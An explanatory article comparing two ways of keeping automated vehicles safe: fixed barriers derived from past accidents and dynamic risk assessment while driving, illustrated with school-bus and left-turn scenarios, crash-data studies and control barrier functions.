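# Two ways to keep autonomous vehicles safe: barriers learned from past accidents and risk assessment while driving

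## The two approaches and where the distinction comes from

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle, under stated conditions and without constant human supervision. Those conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, are its operational design domain (ODD). Some systems may still need a person in the car to take over, but more highly automated ones do not. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Engineers can try to make an ADS safe in two ways. One is to work out beforehand which sequences of events end in accidents and set fixed limits, called barriers, to interrupt those sequences. The other is dynamic risk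 assessment, in which the system estimates the risk of the current situation and of each possible action as it drives, then chooses a safe action.

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped school bus on a two-lane street. The bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reminds drivers that passing the bus is illegal in every US state. A car that follows a fixed rule stops once it detects the lights and the arm, and stays stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back. It doesn't need to locate the children, because lawmakers already took the danger to them into account when they made the rule. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Releases Report on Nationwide Illegal School Bus Passing Laws* traces the rule to a 1934 model code that let drivers pass a stopped bus at up to 10 miles per hour. Later amendments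 introduced today's full stop.

A car that estimates risk also stops, but it takes more steps to reach that decision. It detects a bus, a stretch of street hidden behind the bus, and two children on the opposite pavement. It then considers whether to keep going, slow to walking pace, stop, or pull out around the bus. For each option, the car estimates how likely it is to hit somebody and how badly that person would be hurt, and it chooses to stop because that option has the lowest estimated risk.

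The two cars behave differently when the scene changes slightly. If the bus driver has forgotten to turn on the lights, the rule-following car drives on because its rule isn't triggered, while the risk-estimating car slows down because the children are still there. If the lights are flashing but the pavement looks empty, the rule-following car still waits, while the risk-estimating car may calculate that creeping past is almost harmless and do it. That breaks the law, as real automated cars have done at school buses, and it is dangerous if a child is hidden from the sensors.

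### How an ADS drives, and the terms for what can go wrong

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second. It *perceives* by using software to turn the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It *predicts* where each object will be over the next few seconds. It *plans* a path and a speed, then *acts* by sending commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The 2026 UN regulation covers all four steps. In the draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active ADS performs all the "tactical and operational" functions, meaning it both chooses and executes manoeuvres.

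A fixed rule usually removes options during planning or just before a command reaches the brakes. Risk assessment takes place during prediction and planning. Both approaches need perception, and even a fixed rule depends on good sensors because a car cannot obey the red lights if it does not see them.

A handful of terms recur from here on, and the bus will do to illustrate them. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm if nothing stops it, such as a child hidden behind the bus while a car approaches. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with how severe the harm would be. Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, combine the two by multiplying:

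Risk = severity × probability

Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst accident, so a risk of 100% means the worst accident is happening. Because risk is probability multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a child scores the same as the certainty of an accident one hundredth as bad. A designer who finds it unacceptable to treat the two as equal has to give severity more weight.

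A *barrier* is a fixed measure that prevents a known sequence of events from ending in an accident, or limits the harm if it does. A *safe state* is a condition of the vehicle and its surroundings from which it can still avoid an accident. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour is in a safe state thirty metres short of the bus, but it is no longer in one if it is three metres short and a child is stepping out, even though no accident has happened yet.

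The term *situation awareness* originally applied to people. In *Situacijsko zavedanje voznikov avtomatiziranih vozil*, a study of drivers in partly automated cars, Stojmenova, Tomažič and Sodnik (2021) describe it as "knowing what is going on around you". For an ADS, it means the vehicle's picture of what is around it, what that means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the vehicle detects a large yellow object ahead, identifies it as a school bus letting children off, and predicts that one of them may cross.

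The word "safe" has two meanings in this literature. In one, a state is either safe or not. In the other, used by Voos and Ertle in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a robot is safe if its risk always stays below an accepted level. This makes safety a matter of degree, and someone has to decide what level is acceptable. When comparing two manufacturers' claims, it helps to check which meaning each manufacturer uses.

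### Wardziński's distinction

*Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) compares two strategies for keeping a vehicle safe when its control system must perceive its environment and react to what others do in it. In the first, engineers identify hazardous sequences of events during hazard analysis, then design and build means of avoiding or softening them, "like barriers". In the second, the system assesses the risk of its possible actions while driving and selects the safest, which requires it to maintain situation awareness and predict possible future situations. The paper examines how each strategy applies to autonomous vehicles and how a developer could use it to argue that a vehicle is safe. Engineers now call such an argument, backed by evidence, a safety case.

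Wardziński was already working towards the second strategy in 2006, when he proposed "dynamic situation assessment" as a way to cope with surroundings that keep changing and that the vehicle knows only in part. The difficulties he listed included how certain and complete the available information is and how far the vehicle can trust its sources. He used a simple simulated vehicle as the example. At a conference in Gdańsk in May 2008, he presented a model of a control system that plans the vehicle's movements by assessing the risk of current and foreseen situations. *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (Wardziński, 2008) contrasts this with the traditional method of dividing the world into a safe and an unsafe area and keeping the vehicle out of the unsafe one.

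That traditional method is similar to a barrier, but a barrier blocks a chain of events, whereas the unsafe area is a region the vehicle may not enter, whatever events might lead there. In both, the limit is set before the risk of the particular moment is considered. An unsafe area is hard to define well on a road because it moves with every other car. Rules that require a worst-case safe distance from other vehicles are one way to address this, and they fall somewhere between the two approaches.

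The motion-planning paper illustrates its model with two simulated scenarios and discusses the uncertainty of risk assessment and the need for vehicles to cooperate. The simulations demonstrate the idea but are not evidence that a car built this way has fewer crashes.

Wardziński's barriers come from hazard analysis, and accident records are only one source for it. Engineers also analyze a design component by component, ask experts what could go wrong, and collect near misses. A good hazard analysis can therefore include accidents that have never happened. The barriers of interest here, those learned from past accidents, are a narrower group. Each has firmer evidence behind it, but together they leave more hazards uncovered.

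Later writers used the distinction mostly to argue for doing more during operation and less during development. Voos and Ertle cite Wardziński when they recommend safety measures that work during operation. They argue that measures applied only in development require someone to foresee every hazard, which they consider nearly impossible for a robot that mixes with people. They would still keep the traditional methods, which they say contribute to safety but are not sufficient alone.

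Cost and performance are also reasons to assess risk while driving. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that safety methods fixed at design time force engineers into worst-case assumptions so strict that nobody could develop an autonomous system at a reasonable price. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, similarly argue that a vehicle that assesses its current risk can keep operating in situations where one built for the worst case would have to stop. So part of the appeal of dynamic risk assessment is better performance, which is separate from the claim that it improves safety.

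### Four kinds of barrier

Wardziński's 2008 references include a 1999 paper by Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in accidents and human error. Hollnagel's classification is still a good way to see how varied barriers are. *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers* (Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa, 2002) reports that he defines a barrier as an obstacle or hindrance that either prevents an action or situation or lessens its consequences, and that he divides barriers into four kinds.

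*Physical* barriers, which Hollnagel also calls material, stop movement or absorb harm by being there. Examples include seat belts, airbags and the concrete wall that Portuguese authorities planned at the end of 2015 for the middle of the IC 2, the road between Lisbon and Porto. According to DEKRA's *Roads must be forgiving of mistakes*, 77 people had died in ten years on a three-kilometre section. The wall is a simple example of a barrier learned from accident records, since the authorities planned it in response to repeated deaths in the same place.

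*Functional* barriers block an action until a condition is met. Many cars with automatic transmissions stay locked in park until the driver presses the brake. An ADS that cannot be switched on outside its ODD has the same kind of barrier.

*Symbolic* barriers, such as road signs, traffic lights and the stop arm of a school bus, work only if somebody interprets them. They are easy to ignore. All US states require drivers to stop for the arm and the red lights of a school bus, yet NHTSA's *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses* calls the rate of illegal passing alarmingly high.

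They are also easy to miss. *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (Hollnagel, 2004) opens with a double-decker bus that came off a ferry at Gedser in Denmark in May 2002, took the lane for cars and drove into the low roof of a customs booth. Four people died. The port had already installed height warnings and blinking signals triggered by a photocell, partly because similar accidents had happened there before. The equipment was working, but the driver did not take in the warnings. After the crash the port removed the roof, which eliminated the hazard and the need for a barrier.

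*Immaterial* barriers, which Hollnagel later called "incorporeal", are not present at the scene and depend on what the driver knows. For example, state laws differ on whether a car must stop for a school bus on the far side of a divided highway, and there may be no sign on the road showing which rule applies.

Polet and colleagues sort the four kinds of barrier by what it takes to get past them. An operator can defeat a physical or functional barrier only by tampering with the machine. Crossing a symbolic or immaterial barrier takes almost no effort, and in their field observations people did it more often.

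In an ADS, a programmer can turn a sign that people ignore into a condition that software enforces. While the "stopped school bus" flag is set, the planner cannot choose a path past the bus, which removes the driver's temptation to cheat. But something still has to set the flag. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a review of how various industries use the term, describes an active barrier as a sensor, a decision and an action. In the school-bus rule, the decision and the action can be completely rigid, but sensing still requires interpretation, which can go wrong, so what happened at Gedser could also happen with a computer.

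Sklet found no agreed definition of a safety barrier and proposed a broad one that covers any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate accidents and other unwanted events. Under that definition, a computer that estimates risk and brakes would itself be a barrier, and the two approaches would no longer be distinct. This is why the description above specifies *fixed* measures and *known* sequences. The approaches differ in when the response is decided. Engineers decide a barrier's response before the car leaves the factory or receives its software update, whereas with dynamic risk assessment they decide only the method in advance, and the response depends on how the car interprets its surroundings.

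### What each approach takes for granted

Barriers learned from past accidents depend on future accidents resembling known ones, whereas dynamic risk assessment requires the vehicle to perceive and predict its surroundings well enough to rank its options.

Barriers learned from past accidents assume that future accidents will resemble past ones, but only at the point where the barrier acts. Hollnagel points out that a barrier can work without anyone knowing the precise cause of an event. A sprinkler, for example, puts out a fire however it started. Similarly, a rule to brake for anything solid in the lane covers pedestrians, fallen ladders and escaped horses. Hollnagel's *Risk plus barriers = safety?* nevertheless concludes that barriers are necessary but basically reactive, and cannot guarantee safety on their own. Ertle and colleagues make a related argument by asking why a machine would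 need autonomy at all if engineers could analyse its whole environment in advance.

Ranking actions by risk requires less accuracy than measuring each risk exactly. If stopping is safer than creeping past the bus, the car can get both probabilities wrong and still choose correctly, as long as it puts them in the right order. But a hidden child can reverse the order. Selecting the safest action, as Wardziński puts it, is also a problem because the safest action is often to stay parked. Ertle and colleagues rule out only actions that lead to unacceptable risk, which allows the vehicle to travel. Ranking is then no longer enough, because the car has to know roughly how large a risk is to tell whether it falls below the limit.

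Both assumptions are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. In 2017, for example, Volvo began testing its automated driving systems in Australia. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* reports that the Swedish designers had trained the system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and predict their paths across the road, but it could not handle the way kangaroos move. Swedish accident records would not have helped much either, because they include no accidents involving kangaroos. A simple rule to brake for any large object ahead might have worked, provided the sensors could measure the distance to the animal.

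## From accident records to barriers, step by step

Engineers who want to learn barriers from past accidents collect records, sort them into types, reconstruct what happened, decide where to interrupt it, choose a form for the barrier and test it. A crash between a car turning left and an oncoming car can illustrate all six steps. Where people drive on the right, the turning driver has to cross the oncoming lanes. The turn is called unprotected if there is no green arrow, and the driver then has to choose a gap in the traffic. An automated driving system may be driving either car, and a barrier that helps one may not help the other.

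### 1. Collect the records

Police reports are the largest source of accident records. In the US, NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes and a nationally representative sample of police-reported ones, the Crash Report Sampling System. Both are good for counting how often each kind of crash happens but less useful for explaining why, because officers usually arrive afterwards and often have to guess how fast the cars were going and whether anyone braked.

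In-depth investigations supply some of the missing detail. Specialists measure the scene and the damage, and download data from the event data recorder, a device in the car that stores its speed and braking over the last few seconds. But these investigations cover only a small sample of crashes. NHTSA's study of crash causes between 2005 and 2007 covered 5,471 crashes, whereas US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving cars and other light vehicles in 2004 alone.

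Since 2021 NHTSA has also required ADS operators to report crashes that happen while the system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle struck the other vehicle. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, which can lead to recalls.

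Crash records from automated driving systems (ADSs) should in principle be the best. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that an ADS's sensors capture the vehicle's exact movements and track the others involved, which investigators of ordinary crashes have to approximate from physical evidence. But the public gets only a form and a narrative that the company writes. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency not to publish the narrative or whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Anyone deciding what to exclude from an ODD would want that information. Companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive.

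*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks incident reports below studies that relate crashes to miles driven, because the reports lack mileage. Mileage matters less for designing barriers than for judging a fleet, since a single well-described crash can reveal a sequence of events that nobody had thought of.

### 2. Sort them into pre-crash scenarios

A pre-crash scenario describes what the vehicles were doing and what went wrong just before impact. The standard US list, from *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007), has 37 scenarios. Thirty-six cover 99.4% of police-reported crashes involving a light vehicle, and the last is a catch-all. The list separates left turns across oncoming traffic at junctions with traffic signals from those at junctions without. This is useful because some safety measures, such as having the vehicle wait for a green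 arrow, are only possible at a signal.

Other countries and research projects have their own lists. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical report, surveys them but leaves out test scenarios for an automated driving system's operating domain, so a designer has to add those scenarios separately.

Sorting crashes into types takes some judgment. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a large language model to assign crash types to the narratives in NHTSA's ADS reports. The model chose the right type 74% of the time in cases where the report form allowed a check. Turns across another vehicle's path couldn't be checked directly, because the form shows where the vehicles touched but not which way they were heading.

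The mix of scenarios also varies by place. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) found that crossing and turning collisions made up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, than in the rest of the Phoenix area. They all worked for Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there. They describe an "ODD dilemma" in which the plentiful national data may not match the roads where an ADS will drive, and the local data that do match are scarce.

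### 3. Reconstruct the sequence and draw it

An engineer reconstructs an accident by working out each vehicle's path and speed from damage, photographs, witness statements and any recorder data. For the left turn, the engineer needs to know when the turning car began to move, how far away and how fast the other car was, and what the signal showed.

The next task is to combine many such crashes into one picture. A bow-tie diagram has causes on the left, a loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers on the paths between them. In this case the loss of control is the moment when the turning car is in the path of an oncoming car that can no longer slow down comfortably. A simplified version, written as a table, looks like this:

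| Side of the diagram | Path | Barrier that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | A waiting van hides the oncoming lane | No turn until the car can see far enough |
| Causes | The oncoming car is speeding | A required gap that allows for speeding |
| Causes | The oncoming car runs a red light | No turn until the oncoming car is slowing |
| Causes | The turning car stops halfway across | No turn unless the exit is clear |
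| Consequences | The oncoming car hits the turning car's side | Emergency braking, side airbags |
| Consequences | A driver swerves towards the pavement | Braking in lane before any swerve |

The diagram makes it easy to spot a path without a barrier. But it can also make barriers look independent when they aren't, because they appear on separate lines. Three of the barriers in the table depend on detecting the oncoming car, so low sun in a camera could make all three fail at once. Part of the diagram's left side is also usually guesswork, because police files rarely explain why a driver misjudged a gap.

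### 4. Choose where to break the sequence

The best place for a barrier is often a point that many paths share. All four causes in the table lead to the same decision point, when the turning car leaves its waiting position and enters the oncoming lane. A barrier there, like Hollnagel's sprinkler, can work even if the diagram omits the cause.

The ADS makes that decision only when it is turning. If it is going straight, another driver decides when to turn, and the ADS can only approach more slowly beforehand or brake afterwards. Approaching more slowly is often better. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that an important part of an ADS's safety strategy is to stay out of hazardous situations instead of relying on being able to handle them. For example, an ADS instructed to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable should very rarely need to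 brake much harder than 4 m/s².

### 5. Choose the barrier's form

The most drastic barrier is to exclude a condition from the ODD. The designer can forbid unprotected left turns altogether, or only on roads with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour. The navigation software then finds another route, so the ADS doesn't have to judge a gap in oncoming traffic. Trips become longer, though, and making three right turns instead of one left takes the car past more pedestrians and cyclists. The exclusion also doesn't stop other drivers from turning left in front of the ADS.

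A driving rule allows the turn under certain conditions, such as giving way to oncoming traffic and starting only if the exit is clear. Rules are easy to state and check. But Warg and colleagues caution that obeying a rule such as the speed limit, though relevant to how safe a vehicle seems, does not necessarily affect how often it has accidents. They also caution that it is hard to show that any list of such rules is complete.

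A numerical limit turns "give way" into something a computer can calculate. If the car needs *t* seconds to clear the oncoming lanes, the designer wants a margin of *m* seconds, and the oncoming car is travelling at speed *v*, then that car must be at least this far away:

distance = *v* × (*t* + *m*)

Suppose clearing the lanes takes 4 seconds and the safety margin is 2 seconds. If the oncoming car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, it must be at least 120 metres away. If a van hides everything beyond 70 metres, the autonomous car has to wait. The result depends heavily on *v*, the assumed speed of oncoming cars. If the designer assumes 45 miles per hour and the oncoming car is doing 60, it covers the 120 metres in about 4.5 seconds, and the margin shrinks from 2 seconds to about half a second. Engineers write the limit by hand in this example, but they can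 also train a neural network to find one from driving data.

An emergency function acts once the sequence is under way. An ADS going straight at 20 m/s that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 39 metres to stop. If a car turns across its path 30 metres ahead, the ADS slows to about 11 m/s but still hits it. If the ADS had approached the junction at 15 m/s, it would have stopped in 24 metres and missed the car. Whether the same emergency function succeeds therefore depends on a speed limit set earlier.

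### 6. Test it on old crashes and new ones

The usual test is counterfactual simulation. Engineers replay a reconstructed crash with the ADS in place of one driver and see whether the crash still happens. To isolate the effect of a single barrier, they would run each crash twice, once with the barrier on and once with it off.

Designers also need to hold some crashes back for testing. Adjusting the required gap until it prevents every crash in the file shows only that the gap fits those crashes. It is safer to set the gap using crashes from some years or towns and test it on crashes from others. The test should also include uneventful turns, because a barrier that never lets the car turn would prevent every left-turn crash on record. Public collections can supply some of the unseen cases. For example, *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilt 52 crashes from NHTSA reports, using map data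 to preserve the real road layouts.

The 2021 Chandler study is an early, detailed example of counterfactual simulation with a complete ADS. Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. They had to drop crashes with missing files, crashes with vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as motorcycles and lorries, and crashes on roads that had changed, were not on Waymo's map or had speed limits above 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes, which an outside engineering firm reconstructed without knowing that the work was for Waymo.

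The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move began the conflict, in 52 of them, and the responder, who had to react, in 39. Software that keeps to the speed limit would reach the junction later than the speeding driver it replaces, and could miss the collision by luck. So in most cases the researchers chose a starting position from which the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The simulated human never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

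When the software took the initiator's role, it avoided all 52 crashes without urgent braking or steering. When it took the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the software's vehicle from behind, were unchanged.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it sounds because at least 13 of the original drivers had run a red light, and software that stops at red lights avoids those crashes almost by definition. The score is good evidence that simple rules block common human errors, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it provides little evidence about errors that only an ADS would make.

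The responder results are more informative, and the left turn was where the software struggled most. When it was going straight and another driver turned across its path from the opposite direction, it avoided four of seven crashes. In the other three it braked but ran out of time:

| Left-turn crash | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, Waymo software | Risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
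| First | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% → 12% |
| Second | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% → 0.7% |
| Third | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% → 13% |

Seven cases are far too few to give a reliable success rate. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of four in seven is roughly 18% to 90%. The study also used a single reconstruction of each crash, left out most of the surrounding traffic, and assumed average sensor performance. Some collisions were avoided so narrowly that a small change could have reversed the result. The researchers warn that judging the system on these crashes alone would risk fitting its design to them.

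The comparison is also skewed because every human driver in the file had been in a fatal crash, so the human success rate was zero from the start. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict. In 16 conflicts from the Chandler reconstructions, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, and Waymo's own researchers ran the test. The result still suggests that much of the software's advantage over the original drivers came from paying attention. No real driver does that all the time, as the researchers note, so the advantage is still worth having.

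### What crash records leave out

Many minor crashes never enter a database. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites national estimates that people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police and that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. ADS operators have to report far more, which makes their vehicles look worse than human-driven ones in a simple count.

ADS reports have gaps of their own. Jang found 112 crashes in which the form recorded an airbag deployment, but in at least 20 of them the narrative never mentioned it. The way companies run their fleets can also make the form less useful. In 791 crashes only the ADS vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Jang attributes the imbalance to operators' habit of recovering any vehicle that cannot resume automated driving, however light the damage. A designer who treated towing as a sign of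 severity would give these crashes too much weight.

Avoided crashes leave no record. Suppose the oncoming car was speeding in 40% of left-turn crashes. If 40% of oncoming cars also speed during turns that end safely, speeding doesn't help explain the crashes, but checking this requires records of those safe turns. Crash records also don't show which barriers already work, because the crashes they prevent never happen. Some commenters asked NHTSA to widen its reporting rules, but the agency declined, saying that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on industry.

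The severe crashes that designers most want to prevent are rare. In 2024 the US had 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet that drove 10 million miles at that rate would expect about 0.12 deaths. Minor crashes are more common, but the *RAVE Checklist* cautions that what contributes to them does not necessarily contribute to severe ones. For example, records of parking scrapes may teach a designer very little about fatal left turns.

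### Human crashes and ADS crashes

Most crash records describe human drivers, and an ADS faces different hazards, partly because its own decisions affect which situations it meets. Warg and colleagues point out that a designer can use statistics on typical driving to estimate how often a conventional car will face a given situation, but an ADS that leaves longer gaps or chooses other roads will face it more or less often.

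*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers reports from September 2014 to March 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car hitting a test vehicle from behind, which happened twice as often as rear-end crashes among conventional cars. In 60% of cases, the relative speed was below 10 miles per hour.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, made a more careful comparison. They matched each of 548 ADS crashes in California with five human-driven crashes at the same location, or a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road and at a similar time and day. They then compared the crashes within each group to calculate an odds ratio for each feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more typical of ADS crashes, and a ratio below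 1 means it is more typical of human-driven crashes.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rear-end | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Broadside | 0.17 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret these figures as differences in the chance of an accident, and conclude that ADS are generally safer except when turning or at dawn and dusk. The study design cannot support that conclusion because it compares crashes only with other crashes, not with safe driving. For example, if human drivers had 100 crashes by day and 10 at dusk, and an ADS driving the same distances had 10 by day and 5 at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk would be 5, even though the ADS had half as many dusk crashes as the humans. Abdel-Aty and Ding themselves call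 crash frequency per distance "crucial" in their supplement.

The dusk figure also runs in the opposite direction from the full data, where dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes (3.5%) than of human drivers' crashes (4.9%). The full data also include driver-assistance systems. Matching by time of day may contribute to the reversal, since it leaves little variation in light within each group. The full data also contain crashes in which a person was driving the ADS vehicle manually. If any of those remained among the 548, part of the comparison is between two sets of human drivers.

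Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, raised a more practical objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). He praised the data but said that the statistical approach blurs the specific technical problems. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing a barrier, because an odds ratio for turning does not show whether the car misjudged a gap, hesitated halfway or stopped so suddenly that another vehicle hit it from behind.

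The newest comparison, Jang's, reaches a different result on turns. It covers 828 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compares the mix of crash types among the driverless ones with that in NHTSA's national sample. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These ranges come from using several definitions of a reportable crash, and both findings held under all of them.

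The apparent conflict with Abdel-Aty and Ding arises mostly because their "turning" category covers every kind of turn, whereas Jang separates turns across a path from turns into one. Jang's finding on left turns is still the weaker of the two, because it depends on how the language model sorted the crashes. An upper limit based only on the vehicle movements on the form stayed below 1 in the main comparisons, but rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble ADS driving conditions. Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results provide little evidence about other companies.

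In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with 1 for human drivers. The calculation uses how often a vehicle is struck as a measure of how much it drives. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo think this method is probably unsuitable for an ADS, which controls all of the driving and so can influence how often others hit it. An ADS that brakes abruptly would be hit more often, which would lower its ratio and make it look safer.

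None of this shows why left turns make up a smaller share of crashes. The software may choose gaps in traffic well, its routes may avoid left turns, or other crashes may have become a larger part of the total. Whatever the reason, barriers ranked by crash counts from human drivers will probably be in the wrong order for an ADS.

### Filling the gaps with near misses and simulation

Defenders of the method reply that it can also use near misses, which are far more common than crashes. An ADS can record them in detail even if regulators don't collect them. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) studied Californian crash reports and also looked for combinations of conditions that went with emergency braking by driverless taxis in China. But the vehicle's own software determines when to brake hard, so an ADS will record many false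 near misses if it brakes for shadows, and will miss real ones if it fails to notice a cyclist.

Simulation can also turn one crash into many tests. A single reconstructed left turn becomes 500 tests with ten speeds for the oncoming car, ten starting times for the turning car and five positions for the van that blocks the view. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a method that searches such variations and grades them by how close the vehicles come to colliding. A minimum time to collision of zero is a crash, and more than two seconds counts as free of risk. *CrashAgent* (2025) presents a system that rebuilds crashes from NHTSA reports, adds other road users, and generates a version in which the car avoids the collision.

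Generated crashes can be unrealistic, though. In real crashes, vehicles mostly brake as the collision approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that vehicles in two earlier generators mostly accelerated into the conflict, while its own generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking. A barrier tuned on crashes from the earlier generators would be good at avoiding drivers who try to cause a collision, but most drivers don't behave that way.

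Many invented crashes are also impossible to avoid, so a designer can learn little from them about what the car should have done. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at some sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least five metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By that test, about 40% of the collisions its method produced were avoidable in one set-up, and 84% were avoidable with a different driving system. The stopping formula leaves out reaction time, so these figures may be too high.

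Hazards can also be identified without starting from known crashes. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, start from what the vehicle should do in a scene and ask how it could deviate: by braking, accelerating or steering when it shouldn't, or by failing to when it should. This keeps the list of hazards manageable. An earlier analysis that worked through every internal fault produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios, many of them duplicates, for one limited use of a driverless vehicle. Applied to the left turn, the newer method identifies the hazard of a car that fails to accelerate when it should and stops halfway across the oncoming lanes. Human drivers rarely do that, so a designer who relied on their crash records could easily leave it out.

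## Learning a barrier function from driving data

An engineer can write the required gap for a left turn in one line. Most limits are harder to write down, because whether a car can still avoid a crash depends on its speed, its tyres, its heading and what other road users do. A *control barrier function* reduces these factors to one number, *h*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Engineers write the formula for *h* by hand in simple cases and train a neural network to approximate it in others. Training normally ends before the car goes on the road, so a learned *h* is still a fixed barrier, although the commands it allows change from moment to moment.

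### The condition and the filter

To stop *h* from falling below zero, the designer limits how fast it may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The lower *h* is, the lower the maximum rate at which it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. With α = 1 per second, *h* can lose at most 63% of its value in a second, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

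A *safety filter* enforces the condition. If the planner's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. When the filter has to adjust several inputs at once, such as steering and braking, finding the closest command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) works through a case with only one input, an object approaching a wall. The problem is then trivial, because the filter takes the larger of the planner's command and the smallest command that satisfies the condition.

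A car approaching a fixed obstacle works the same way. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the hardest the car can brake, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

If the car brakes at a rate *a*, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by *v* every second, while the stopping distance shrinks by *va*/*b*. So d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *va*/*b*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives the least braking the filter will accept:

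*a* ≥ *b*(1 − α*h*/*v*)

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s² and is 30 metres from the obstacle, with α = 1. It needs 18.75 metres to stop, so *h* is 11.25 metres, and it must brake at at least 6 × (1 − 11.25/15) = 1.5 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter leaves its command unchanged. If the car is still travelling at 15 m/s when it is 18.75 metres from the obstacle, *h* is zero and the filter requires the full 6 m/s². At that speed, the filter requires no braking when the obstacle is more than 33.75 metres away.

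The choice of α determines how late the filter intervenes. With α = 2, it would not intervene until the car was 26.25 metres from the obstacle, and it would then have to brake harder.

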